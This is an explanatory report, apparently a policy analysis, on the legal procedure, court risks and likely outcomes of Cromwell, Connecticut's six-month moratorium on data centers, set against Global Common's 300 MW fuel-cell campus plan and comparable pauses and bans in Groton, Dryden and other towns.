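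A moratorium adopted this way is a zoning regulation, so the commission must follow the same steps as for a permanent rule. It must file the wording with the town clerk ten days before the hearing and publish notice of the hearing in a newspaper twice. The first notice must appear 10 to 15 days before the hearing, and the last at least two days before. When the commission votes, it must state on the record whether the change is consistent with the town's plan of conservation and development, which sets out how the town wants to grow over the long term.

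The commission must also notify the regional council of governments at least 30 days before the hearing if a zoning change affects land within 500 feet of another town, as a townwide moratorium normally would. For a hearing on December 3, the notice was due by November 3, nearly three weeks before the deadline for filing the wording with the clerk. Whether Cromwell sent it on time is unconfirmed. A late notice would give Global Common a technical argument against the moratorium, though it might not succeed.

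These steps take time, so a town can't always stop an application it sees coming. When Groton's commission decided in April 2022 to pursue a moratorium, it expected the process to take several months, according to CT Examiner's *Groton to Consider Moratorium on Data Center Development* (2022). It adopted the moratorium in June as a zoning text amendment.

### Would the moratorium survive in court?

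A commission acts as a legislature when it changes its regulations, so judges give it broad discretion, even if they would have voted differently. They generally ask whether the change fits the town's overall plan for its land and is reasonably related to the purposes of zoning, such as health, safety and the orderly use of land.

Under *Arnold Bernhard*, a court in effect also considers whether a moratorium's length is reasonable. The moratorium should be short, serve a stated purpose such as revising the regulations, and last no longer than the revision requires.

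Cromwell's six-month moratorium compares well on length, since it is shorter than Westport's pause and half as long as the one New Haven has considered. Its aim is harder to judge without the text, but the commission could easily have a good one. In an outline of its own next steps, the Town of Cornwall (2026) noted that many Connecticut towns have little or no zoning language on data centers. Even towns that allow data centers may have written their rules with something like Norwalk's 16 MW building in mind.

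The basis of Global Common's by-right letter could matter here. If Cromwell's regulations name data centers and allow them, the company can argue that the town has already studied and settled the question. If the letter instead relies on fitting a data center into an older, broader category, the case for rewriting the regulations is much stronger. Groton had that problem, and its commission wanted new rules partly to distinguish data centers from "telecommunication facilities," according to CT Examiner. It is unconfirmed which situation applies in Cromwell, but anyone can check the town's table of permitted uses.

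Global Common's best argument would be that the moratorium is a disguised refusal of its project. The town had told the company that its use was allowed, but after a crowd objected, the commission stopped a whole category of building, although only one developer is known to have proposed one. If commissioners said at the hearing that they wanted to kill the project, the recording would help the company much more than any newspaper headline.

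The town could reply that the pause covers every data center in Cromwell, whoever proposes it, and that nobody can rewrite rules without a specific case in mind. Commissions often notice a gap in their regulations because of a pending project. Connecticut judges also tend to rely more on the reasons a commission gives as a body, when it gives them, than on what individual members said. And it is reasonable to want to study a 300 MW gas-fueled power plant beside a row of houses.

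The town would probably win that argument over the first six months. Its position would weaken if the commission had hired no consultant, held no workshops and drafted nothing by spring, because the pause would then have no visible purpose except delay. The town could easily defend one extension to finish a nearly complete draft, but a series of extensions would look like a ban that the commission had never openly debated.

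The by-right letter gives Global Common little protection by itself, because the commission can change the rules the letter describes. A developer who has spent heavily because of an official's assurance can sometimes hold a town to it, but Connecticut courts rarely accept that argument. The company would have to show that the official had the authority to bind the town and that changing the rules would cause the company a substantial loss.

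A claim for compensation would also be difficult. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The Court suggested that any moratorium longer than a year deserves special skepticism, but Cromwell's lasts only six months and leaves the landowner free to pursue every other use the zone allows.

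### The rule on filed applications

Section 8-2h of the General Statutes protects an application that met the zoning regulations when the developer filed it. The commission can't require that application to comply with a change that takes effect later, or reject it for not complying. The protection covers only filed applications, so an option on the land, a preliminary layout or a gas contract doesn't count.

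| When Global Common files | Rules that would apply |
|---|---|
| Before the moratorium takes effect | The old regulations |
| While it is in force | The moratorium, so the town would normally refuse the application |
| After it ends, with new regulations in effect | The new regulations |
| After it ends, with no new regulations yet | The old regulations |

There is no confirmed filing from before the vote. But the statute uses the date a zoning change takes effect, which is some time after the vote. Global Common could therefore still have filed in time during the days between the vote and the newspaper notice, so the planning office's December records are worth checking along with those from the fall.

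#### If the company filed in time

If Global Common submitted a site plan on December 1, state law would treat the commission as having received it at its next regular meeting or 35 days later, whichever came first, so no later than January 5. The commission would then have 65 days to decide, until March 11 at the latest. If the company agreed to the maximum extension of another 65 days, the deadline would be May 15, still before the moratorium ended.

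The commission would have to review the plan under the old regulations. It couldn't use the moratorium to delay the plan indefinitely, because Connecticut law presumes approval of a site plan when a commission misses its deadline. If the site includes wetlands, the commission has to wait for the wetlands agency's decision, and its own deadline can be extended to allow for that.

A rushed filing would have weaknesses, though. The plan has to meet the old regulations, and it might not if it lacked a drainage design or another required document. If the commission refused it for a good reason, a second application would fall under the rules in force by then. A plan for only the 40 MW first phase would protect only that phase, leaving most of the campus subject to later rule changes.

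The kind of application also matters, because section 8-2h covers applications to zoning bodies. In 2022, Scannell Properties, the company behind the Geer Street warehouse plan, filed a wetlands application for a 241,800-square-foot warehouse in South Windsor. The next day the commission there unanimously adopted a year-long pause on new warehouses, as Hartford Business Journal's *South Windsor adopts a year-long moratorium on new warehouses* reported. Scannell appears to have been trying to file before the vote, but a wetlands application by itself probably would not have locked in the zoning rules.

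#### If it had not filed

This is the more likely case, since Global Common was planning to apply in early 2027. If it applied in February, the town would normally send the application back. The company might still want to apply, because if a court later threw out the moratorium, Global Common could argue that the town had wrongly refused the application and should treat it as filed on the day it arrived.

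Otherwise the company has to wait, and what it can do in June depends on whether the commission has put new regulations into effect. If it has, they apply. If the moratorium has expired and the new regulations are still a draft, Global Common could file the next day and hold the town to the old ones. The moratorium would then have only delayed the company by a few months. If the commission fell behind, it would have to finish the rules or extend the moratorium before it expired, because an extension adopted afterward could come too late.

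### The fuel cells and the Siting Council

A town's zoning moratorium may not bind a power plant, because the legislature gave the Connecticut Siting Council the main authority over where power plants go. State law still lets local zoning and wetlands bodies issue orders restricting a proposed plant's location, but the developer can appeal those orders to the council, which can change or cancel them with six votes. Cromwell could therefore object to the fuel cells but couldn't stop them if the council disagreed.

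The council has two main procedures, and cell tower disputes in Cromwell have involved both. In a docket, the developer applies for a Certificate of Environmental Compatibility and Public Need, as Sprint Nextel did for a site at 160 West Street, according to the Connecticut Siting Council's *Facility List*. In a petition, the developer asks the council to rule that a project doesn't need a certificate. T-Mobile petitioned to replace a gas station sign at 207 West Street with a cell tower pole, and the council approved the petition in January 2007, according to an older version of the list, *Facility List Cromwell*.

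Of the two, a docket is much more demanding. The developer has to consult the town before applying, and the council takes evidence and holds a public hearing. For a power plant, the council must also find a public benefit, which generally means the state needs the plant for reliable electricity or for a competitive electricity market. Global Common could have trouble meeting that standard, since a plant that serves one private campus isn't obviously needed for either.

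Size usually decides whether a plant needs a petition or a docket. The first phase, under the 65 MW limit for customer-side generators, could use a petition if it met state air and water standards. The full plant would seem to need a docket, but the siting statute separately lists "any fuel cell" with no size limit. Global Common could argue that the full plant also qualifies for a petition unless the council finds a substantial adverse environmental effect. The council might well hesitate to apply "any fuel cell" to about 1,000 units at once. There is no known ruling on a fuel cell plant of this size.

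The choice of procedure affects the timing. An agency in Connecticut normally has 180 days to rule on a petition, almost exactly as long as the moratorium. If Global Common petitioned in December, it could have a ruling on the fuel cells around the time the town started accepting applications again.

Such an approval would cover the fuel cells and related equipment. It wouldn't cover the data center buildings, because a data center uses electricity and isn't an energy facility under the siting law, so they would still need the commission's approval. Without the data center, the fuel cell plant would have no customer on the site, and selling 300 MW to the grid instead would require a far larger connection than the company has described. Investors would be unlikely to pay for the power plant before the data center was approved.

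State approval of the fuel cells could still pressure the town. The commission would then review a data center beside a power plant it couldn't refuse, and the developer would say that the state had already found the most industrial part of the project acceptable.

### What else can go on during the pause

A zoning moratorium doesn't stop a company from raising money, signing a gas contract, exercising its option on the land or applying to the state for air permits. Global Common can also keep looking for partners, though a partner would have to accept more risk than before and might want to see the new rules first.

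The company could also negotiate a host municipality fee agreement with the Town Council. Groton's moratorium allowed such talks, according to CT Examiner, because it covered applications to the commission, not negotiations with the council. Cromwell's council would have some reason to wait, since it can't set a sensible fee for a project before knowing what the rules will allow.

The zoning moratorium might not stop Global Common from applying to the wetlands agency, which works under a different law from the zoning commission. Morris tried to cover its other land use bodies in the text of its moratorium, but a zoning commission may not have the power to decide which applications a separate agency accepts.

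The wetlands commission could be a bigger obstacle than zoning. Scannell had assembled 250 acres in Cromwell for a warehouse that needed no zoning relief, according to The Commercial Record (2022), but the commission voted four to three to deny the wetlands permit.

*Connecticut mulls over statewide moratorium on AI data centers* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff wants to keep large AI data centers out of the state for now, and that lawmakers have discussed a statewide moratorium. If one passed in the 2027 session, Cromwell might get more time without extending its own moratorium. Depending on the wording, a state law could also cover the fuel cells, which the town's moratorium probably can't.

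### Who could appeal, and when

Anyone the moratorium harms in a specific, personal way can appeal to the Superior Court within 15 days after the town publishes notice of the decision. That deadline should be no later than about January 2, 2027. The owner of the Geer Street land would almost certainly qualify. Global Common probably would too, because its exclusive option gives it a stake the general public doesn't have, though the town might contest that.

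An appeal may not help either of them much. Land use cases often take more than six months, and a court can dismiss a case as moot once the moratorium has expired, because there is nothing left to overturn. The company might do better to spend the money on its site plan. An appeal would make more sense if the commission extended the moratorium, or if the company had filed an application in time and the town refused to process it, in which case the company could ask a judge to order the town to act.

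Later decisions have their own routes:

| Decision | Usual appeal |
|---|---|
| New zoning regulations | Superior Court, within 15 days of published notice |
| Approval or refusal of a site plan or special permit | Superior Court, within 15 days of published notice |
| Wetlands permit | Superior Court, within 15 days of published notice |
| Siting Council ruling | Superior Court, generally within 45 days |

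People who own land within 100 feet of the site can appeal a zoning approval without proving any particular harm. Other residents have to show how the project would affect them personally, which may be difficult for someone on the far side of town. Connecticut's environmental protection act lets any person intervene earlier, during an agency's proceeding, to argue that a project would cause unreasonable pollution. For residents who care mostly about the fuel cells, the Siting Council would be a better place to intervene than town hall. A zoning case can go beyond the Superior Court only if the Appellate Court agrees to hear it.

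### What the commission has to finish by June

The commission has less than six months to write anything, because permanent rules need the same notices and hearing as the moratorium did. Working backward from June 3 gives roughly this schedule:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 5 | Send the draft to the regional council of governments |
| April 25 | File the wording with the town clerk and publish the first notice |
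| May 5 | Hold the public hearing |
| Late May | Vote |
| Before June 3 | Publish notice of the decision so that the rules can take effect |

That leaves four months for study and drafting, with the holidays at the start. If the hearing runs to a second or third night, as Wallingford's did on its data center amendment, the town will have almost no spare time. Groton's experience suggests six months is tight. Its commission did not send draft rules to a public hearing until almost a year after it adopted its moratorium, according to The Day's *Groton’s proposed data center regs to go to public hearing*.

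The commission's biggest choice is whether to keep data centers as a by-right use. It could remove them from the list of permitted uses, allow only small ones, or require a special permit. A special permit would give the commission more discretion than a site plan review, but less freedom to refuse than residents may expect. In *McLoughlin v. Planning and Zoning Commission of the Town of Bethel*, the commission had turned down a crematory because of its supposed effects. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that a commission may refuse a special permit under general standards only on evidence about the specific site. CBIA's *Breaking Ground* (2022), a law firm's article about the case, says that speculation about harm isn't enough.

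For Cromwell, that is a strong reason to write numbers into the rules. With only a general ban on disturbing neighbors, the commission will need an expert on this site to defend a refusal. The developer would instead have to show that its design complies if the rules set a nighttime limit at the property line, including a separate limit for low-pitched sound. The rules could also require a noise study of the full campus and the details Global Common has not published about backup power, water and the grid connection.

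Groton's draft rules, for example, would have required a special permit for any data center that wasn't just an accessory to another business. Applicants would have needed a fire suppression plan and agreements showing that the water and electric utilities could meet their demand. The draft also banned evaporative cooling and the use of fossil fuels to generate power, except during an unforeseen outage.

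A copy of that fossil fuel ban would directly affect the Cromwell plan, but the Siting Council could override it. Cromwell would have stronger authority to regulate the computer buildings, including their cooling equipment and distance from homes. The town could still state its position on gas for the council to consider.

The commission will probably need outside help with this, at least from an acoustic engineer and a lawyer who knows the siting law. It is unconfirmed whether the town has set aside money for either or assigned anyone to write the first draft.

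## What followed when other towns paused data centers?

Few towns that paused data centers have finished the process. The clearest completed cases ended in bans. Groton, Connecticut, banned data centers over 12,500 square feet after a one-year moratorium, and Dryden, New York, banned all data centers after an 18-month one. Residents had usually turned against the projects before the pause began, so it is hard to say how much difference the pause made.

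### Groton turns down a host agreement

Groton, on the coast about 35 miles southeast of Cromwell, appears to be the only Connecticut town that has completed a data center moratorium. Two developers wanted to build there. In April 2021 the Town Council signed a host municipality fee agreement with Gotspace Data Partners for land off Route 117. NE Edge, which a former Gotspace partner helped found, then asked for its own agreement for a site south of Interstate 95.

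NE Edge offered Groton $3.5 million a year, or $105 million over 30 years before planned increases, plus about $7.2 million for schools, according to The Day's *Groton Town Council votes to discontinue efforts to pursue agreement*. Residents objected to noise, environmental effects and possible loss of property value. Councilor Bruce Jones visited four data centers in New York and New Jersey and said he could not support the agreement as it stood. Councilor Melinda Cassiere wanted an expert to study the noise first.

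In March 2022, Groton's council voted five to one, with three abstentions, to end talks with NE Edge. Four days earlier, NE Edge had asked for time to meet the neighbors and revise its plan. Rachael Franco, who cast the one vote against ending the talks, worried that Groton was telling businesses to go away, though she too would have rejected the agreement that night because of the noise.

That vote applied only to the fee agreement. Groton's zoning official had decided that a data center counted as a "telecommunication facility," which the regulations allowed with site plan approval, so a developer willing to give up the state tax exemptions might still have been able to apply.

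### The one-year pause

The Planning and Zoning Commission addressed that possibility in June 2022 by deciding to stop accepting applications for data centers over 5,000 square feet for one year, starting July 15. The zoning official had recommended a minimum size because a broader rule might have prevented the town hall from replacing a server, CT Examiner reported. He found that similar regulations around the country commonly exempted anything up to 5,000 square feet.

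The same text amendment removed data centers from the telecommunications category, according to The Day's *Groton approves one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*. That gave Groton some protection if the moratorium expired before the new rules were ready, because developers could no longer rely on the old category. Cromwell could do the same if Global Common's by-right letter depends on a similarly broad category.

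Groton had hired a consultant, Horsley Witten Group, two months before the pause. For $7,000, the firm agreed to research water use, fuel, electronic waste, fire suppression and other effects, to discuss its findings with the commission, and to draft regulations. Its early advice was to keep data centers in light industrial zones and regulate those of 10,000 square feet or more. The fee suggests a small town can afford a general study, but $7,000 would not pay for much expert analysis of a 300 MW campus.

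### The 2023 rules

The commission unanimously adopted permanent rules on June 27, 2023. They took effect on July 14, just as the year-long moratorium ended. Besides the limits on fossil fuels and evaporative cooling, the rules restrict data centers to industrial zones and cap them at 12,500 square feet, according to The Day's *Groton approves region's first data center regulations*. A data center can't be within 1,500 feet of a property that has another one. In most zones, a business can have a data center for its own use, but the data center can't exceed 1,000 square feet or 20 percent of the main use.

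The cap came from a survey of large local businesses, Data Center Dynamics reported. A commission member said the largest data center in the survey was Pfizer's, at about 12,000 square feet. The survey was a reasonable way to find out what local companies needed, but it did not show that a larger data center would harm its neighbors. Chris Regan, who had worked for NE Edge, told the commission that the rule would keep data centers out of town entirely. He was nearly right about companies that build data centers to serve outside customers. Each of NE Edge's two proposed buildings would have been 20 times the limit.

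A cap on floor area is also an imprecise way to control noise or electricity use. At the density of CyrusOne's Norwalk data center, 12,500 square feet would hold about 1.3 MW of computing equipment, but AI equipment could draw several times as much power in the same space. Cromwell could avoid that problem by setting its limit in megawatts.

### Other decisions in Connecticut

Cromwell's pause is the shortest of those below, and it responds to the largest proposal.

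| Town | Length | Scope | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cromwell | Six months, adopted December 2026 | Data centers; exact definition unconfirmed | Global Common's 300 MW plan | In progress |
| Groton | One year from July 2022 | Data centers over 5,000 square feet | Plans by two developers | Permanent ban on those over 12,500 square feet |
| Trumbull | Two years from September 2026 | New data centers | Unconfirmed | In progress; an existing site could still become an AI data center |
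| East Lyme | Indefinite, from October 2026 | All data centers | No project; uncertainty about their effects | Ban in force |
| New Haven | 12 months, proposed July 2026 | New data centers and conversions | No zoning rules for data centers | Final vote unconfirmed |
| Morris | 12 months in a March 2026 draft | Data centers and battery storage | No named project | Adoption unconfirmed |
| Cornwall | Permanent | Data centers and battery storage | No named project | Commissioners backed a ban in August 2026; adoption unconfirmed |
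| Wallingford | No pause | One watershed district | A developer's request | Data centers allowed by special permit, with size caps |

Trumbull's Town Council adopted a moratorium on new data centers on September 9, effective immediately. Many residents at the hearing said it was not enough, according to Larkin's *Trumbull Town Council Oks moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Demolition had already begun on one of three buildings at the former Nasdaq data center in Trumbull Corporate Park. Two days after the vote, Pennello's *Trumbull could become home to one of CT's first AI data centers* (2026) reported that a decades-old data center in town could still become an AI site.

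Trumbull's experience shows that a pause on new construction can leave some data center activity unrestricted. Connecticut law generally protects a lawful use that already exists when a town changes its zoning, so an owner can often keep operating and replace old equipment. In Cromwell, a moratorium that covered only new buildings could also fail to stop the conversion of an office building into a data center.

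East Lyme lies across Niantic Bay from the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, where NE Edge had wanted to build a data center. The Day's *East Lyme and Waterford residents join to discuss data center concerns* (2023) reported that six East Lyme residents went to a meeting about the plan that year and realized the noise might reach them too. East Lyme's ban can't stop a data center in Waterford, even one near East Lyme homes.

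Anne Thurlow, who chairs East Lyme's Zoning Commission, wanted to ban data centers "until we know more about them," Moritz and Lockhart reported. Towns usually give that reason for a moratorium, which expires unless the town acts. East Lyme's ban will stay in force unless somebody persuades the commission to lift it, though Thurlow pointed out that the town could reverse the ban.

New Haven planned to spend more time on study. Hartford Business Journal reported that city staff would convene a working group, which would have six months, the length of Cromwell's entire pause, to recommend zoning standards. The city would then have another six months to turn the recommendations into law.

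Morris's March draft set a 12-month pause, but Mullen (2026) calls it a two-year moratorium in *Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers*, a memo for Cornwall's commission. Morris may have lengthened the pause before adopting it, or the memo may be wrong.

Cornwall's commissioners proposed a permanent ban without first adopting a moratorium. The proposed text would define and prohibit both uses but still allow small server rooms that serve another permitted business. Its definition of a data center includes the backup generators, substations and batteries on the site. That wording could be useful in Cromwell, though it would be subject to the Siting Council's power over the fuel cells.

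### Wallingford's different choice

Wallingford's commission acted before the 2026 wave of pauses, probably in 2024. It allowed data centers in the watershed district by special permit. It capped buildings at 250,000 square feet per parcel and 400,000 across the district, according to Hartford Business Journal. NE Edge's 300 MW plan in Waterford would have been almost four times that district limit.

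Kristen Demilio, who represented the trust selling about 26 acres in the district, argued that a warehouse could go there without a special permit or a public hearing and would bring more traffic and noise than a data center. Residents were not choosing between a data center and open space, she said, and she called the data center the "least bad option." Neighbors worried about a low-frequency hum and the effect on the Muddy River. Commissioner Jeffrey Kohan asked, "What do other towns know that we don't?" and cast the only vote against the change.

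Demilio had an interest in the sale, but her argument about alternatives was fair. It also applies to Cromwell, where a warehouse has already been proposed on Geer Street. Wallingford also shows that a commission can write data center rules without first adopting a moratorium, at least when a developer asks for them and has no right to build yet. The developer had no tenant at the time, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone later applied to build.

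### Six-month pauses and the national count

Outcomes are least documented for pauses as short as Cromwell's. Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a 180-day pause, and Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted a six-month pause in September 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*. Without an extension, the Prince George's pause would have ended around March 2026. Whether either county extended its pause, replaced it with rules or let it lapse is unconfirmed, as is the outcome of a six-month pause in Gorham, Maine.

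Charlotte, North Carolina, chose an even shorter pause of 150 days, due to expire on November 5, 2026. State law limits how the city can regulate data centers, and in June it was unclear what staff would recommend when the pause ended, according to The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026). What the city did in November is unconfirmed.

AI Now Institute, a research group that supports moratoriums, recommends that they last at least 180 days to give towns time to notify and involve residents. Cromwell's six months barely meets that minimum, and Dryden had to extend even an 18-month pause. Cromwell could save time by starting from Groton's text, but an extension would not be surprising.

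There is no confirmed current national count of local moratoriums, and a count from last spring would probably be far too low. *Connecticut Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, listed only two in the state as of April: Groton's, which had ended, and Morris's, which was still a draft. Trumbull and Cromwell have since adopted moratoriums.

Large cities have also adopted moratoriums. San Diego's council approved one unanimously in October, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). San Jose followed in November, pausing projects while it writes new standards, according to Menconi's *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (2026).

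### Do pauses lead to careful rules?

Supporters of pauses say a town with no data center rules needs time to write them. In Fortune (2026), a researcher who studies local responses to data centers argued that short pauses let communities consider where to allow them and how to regulate their noise, water and electricity. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year pause for this purpose. East Fishkill, New York, passed a three-year pause. Councilmember Marianne Flores hoped to use the time for a task force of planners, engineers, utility experts, business leaders and residents, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3 year data center freeze* (2026).

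Groton finished its data center rules on time, which is good evidence that a small town can do so. The rules address specific problems that residents raised, such as noise, cooling and fuel. The commission could have written most of them without banning every large data center, so the study alone does not explain the size cap. Public opposition probably mattered more. About 15 to 20 people spoke for the rules at the final hearing, and the only two who spoke against them had ties to companies interested in building data centers.

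AEP Ohio, an electric utility, offers a better example of a pause that ended in rules instead of a ban. It stopped accepting new data center connections in central Ohio from 2023 until July 2025. Companies could then apply again, but state regulators protected other customers by requiring large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, even if they used less. A utility has a narrower job than a zoning commission because it doesn't have to decide whether a data center belongs beside a neighborhood.

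### Do pauses work as bans?

Critics suspect that some towns have already decided to reject data centers when they adopt a pause. In Charlotte, one critic was concerned about "the intentions of whatever the next step is." Dryden's experience gives that suspicion some support. After an 18-month moratorium and a short extension, its town board voted unanimously in February 2026 to ban data centers and cryptocurrency facilities permanently, according to 607 News Now's *Dryden Town Board bans data centers* (2026). The town supervisor called support for the ban "overwhelming."

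But the same opposition may lead to a moratorium and later a ban, without the moratorium making the ban more likely. East Lyme adopted its ban directly. The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing* reported that 86.3 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban in June 2026. In Harford County, Maryland, residents demanded a ban at more than ten consecutive council meetings before they got it, according to Hines-Acosta.

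Opposition can also end a project without a pause. In Nottingham, New Hampshire, a developer had already withdrawn its plan when residents voted 1,335 to 143 for a 12-month moratorium, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). The moratorium could still prevent a new proposal.

Delay alone can still hurt a developer. The Day's *Data center developer appeals Groton's regulations* reported that Gotspace claimed Groton's moratorium "chilled" landowners and potential investors. The claim is plausible because investors dislike uncertainty and a landowner may not wait a year to sell. But the pause was not Gotspace's only problem, since the company had gone 14 months between signing its host agreement and the moratorium vote without applying to the commission.

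These cases probably make bans look more common than they are, because a fight that ends in a ban attracts reporters, while a town that adopts ordinary zoning rules may get no coverage outside its local paper. The cases suggest that a ban on hyperscale data centers is a realistic outcome of Cromwell's moratorium, but not an inevitable one.

### Do pauses send projects elsewhere?

The AI Now Institute warns that local moratoriums can push data centers into neighboring places with weaker protections. It cites a project that, after local opposition, moved from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi, where it would affect the air and water of many of the same people.

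Groton's experience partly supports the warning. After the council rejected NE Edge, the company's manager, Thomas Quinn, said it was still interested in the area and would look at "every option." By March 2023 NE Edge had an agreement with Waterford, two towns to the west. The Commercial Record reported that opposition had come mostly from suburban shoreline towns, while some rural towns welcomed the possible revenue.

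The moratorium was probably not the main reason for NE Edge's move, because the council had ended the fee talks three months before the commission adopted it. Millstone's electricity was also a strong attraction. Groton's refusal sent the proposal to Waterford, but the project later stalled and the data center has not yet been built.

The gas pipelines that attracted Global Common to Cromwell also cross other towns. If the company moved its plan to one of those towns, Cromwell would avoid the noise and lose the tax revenue, but the carbon dioxide emissions and the effect on gas prices would be much the same. A moratorium can therefore protect a town's residents from noise, but only a state or regional policy could do much about emissions or gas prices.

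### Lawsuits

Gotspace sued Groton for more than $5 billion on July 14, 2023, the day the new rules took effect. The company alleged a racketeering conspiracy between town officials and NE Edge. Town Manager John Burt said there was no justification for the suit, which had not been served on the town when The Day reported on it. No ruling in the case has come to light.

A second Groton suit, which looks more conventional, came from the owner of the NE Edge site. The owner had agreed to sell 168 acres for $5.25 million, but the sale depended on the host agreement. After the council ended the talks, the owner sued for more than $2 million, according to The Day's *Land owner of rejected data center proposal suing Groton*. The owner's lawyer said the data center would have used only 13 acres and that the zoning at the time allowed it. The suit concerns the council's vote, not the moratorium,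 and its outcome is unconfirmed. The owner of the Geer Street land could have a similar complaint if Cromwell's decisions caused a sale to fall through.

Hill County, Texas, gave up its moratorium two weeks after adopting it. A developer had sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The commissioners replaced the pause with a development checklist, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. Cromwell is in a much stronger legal position because Connecticut courts have accepted zoning moratoriums.

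A pending case in Chatham County, North Carolina, is closer to Cromwell's situation. ECO TIP West, the developer of a planned 750 MW data center, says it spent more than $11 million after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the use was allowed by right. It argues that state law protects the project from the county's later moratorium. Global Common's by-right letter is weaker than a permit, and Connecticut law protects filed applications, not money spent in preparation.

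Developers have sued over outright bans too. Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers and denied Hexa Builders' application to build a million-square-foot one. The company then sued for $300 million, alleging violations of equal protection and free speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The case had moved to federal court by July 2026. The $300 million is only what the developer asked for, but even a weak claim of that size can be expensive for a town to defend.
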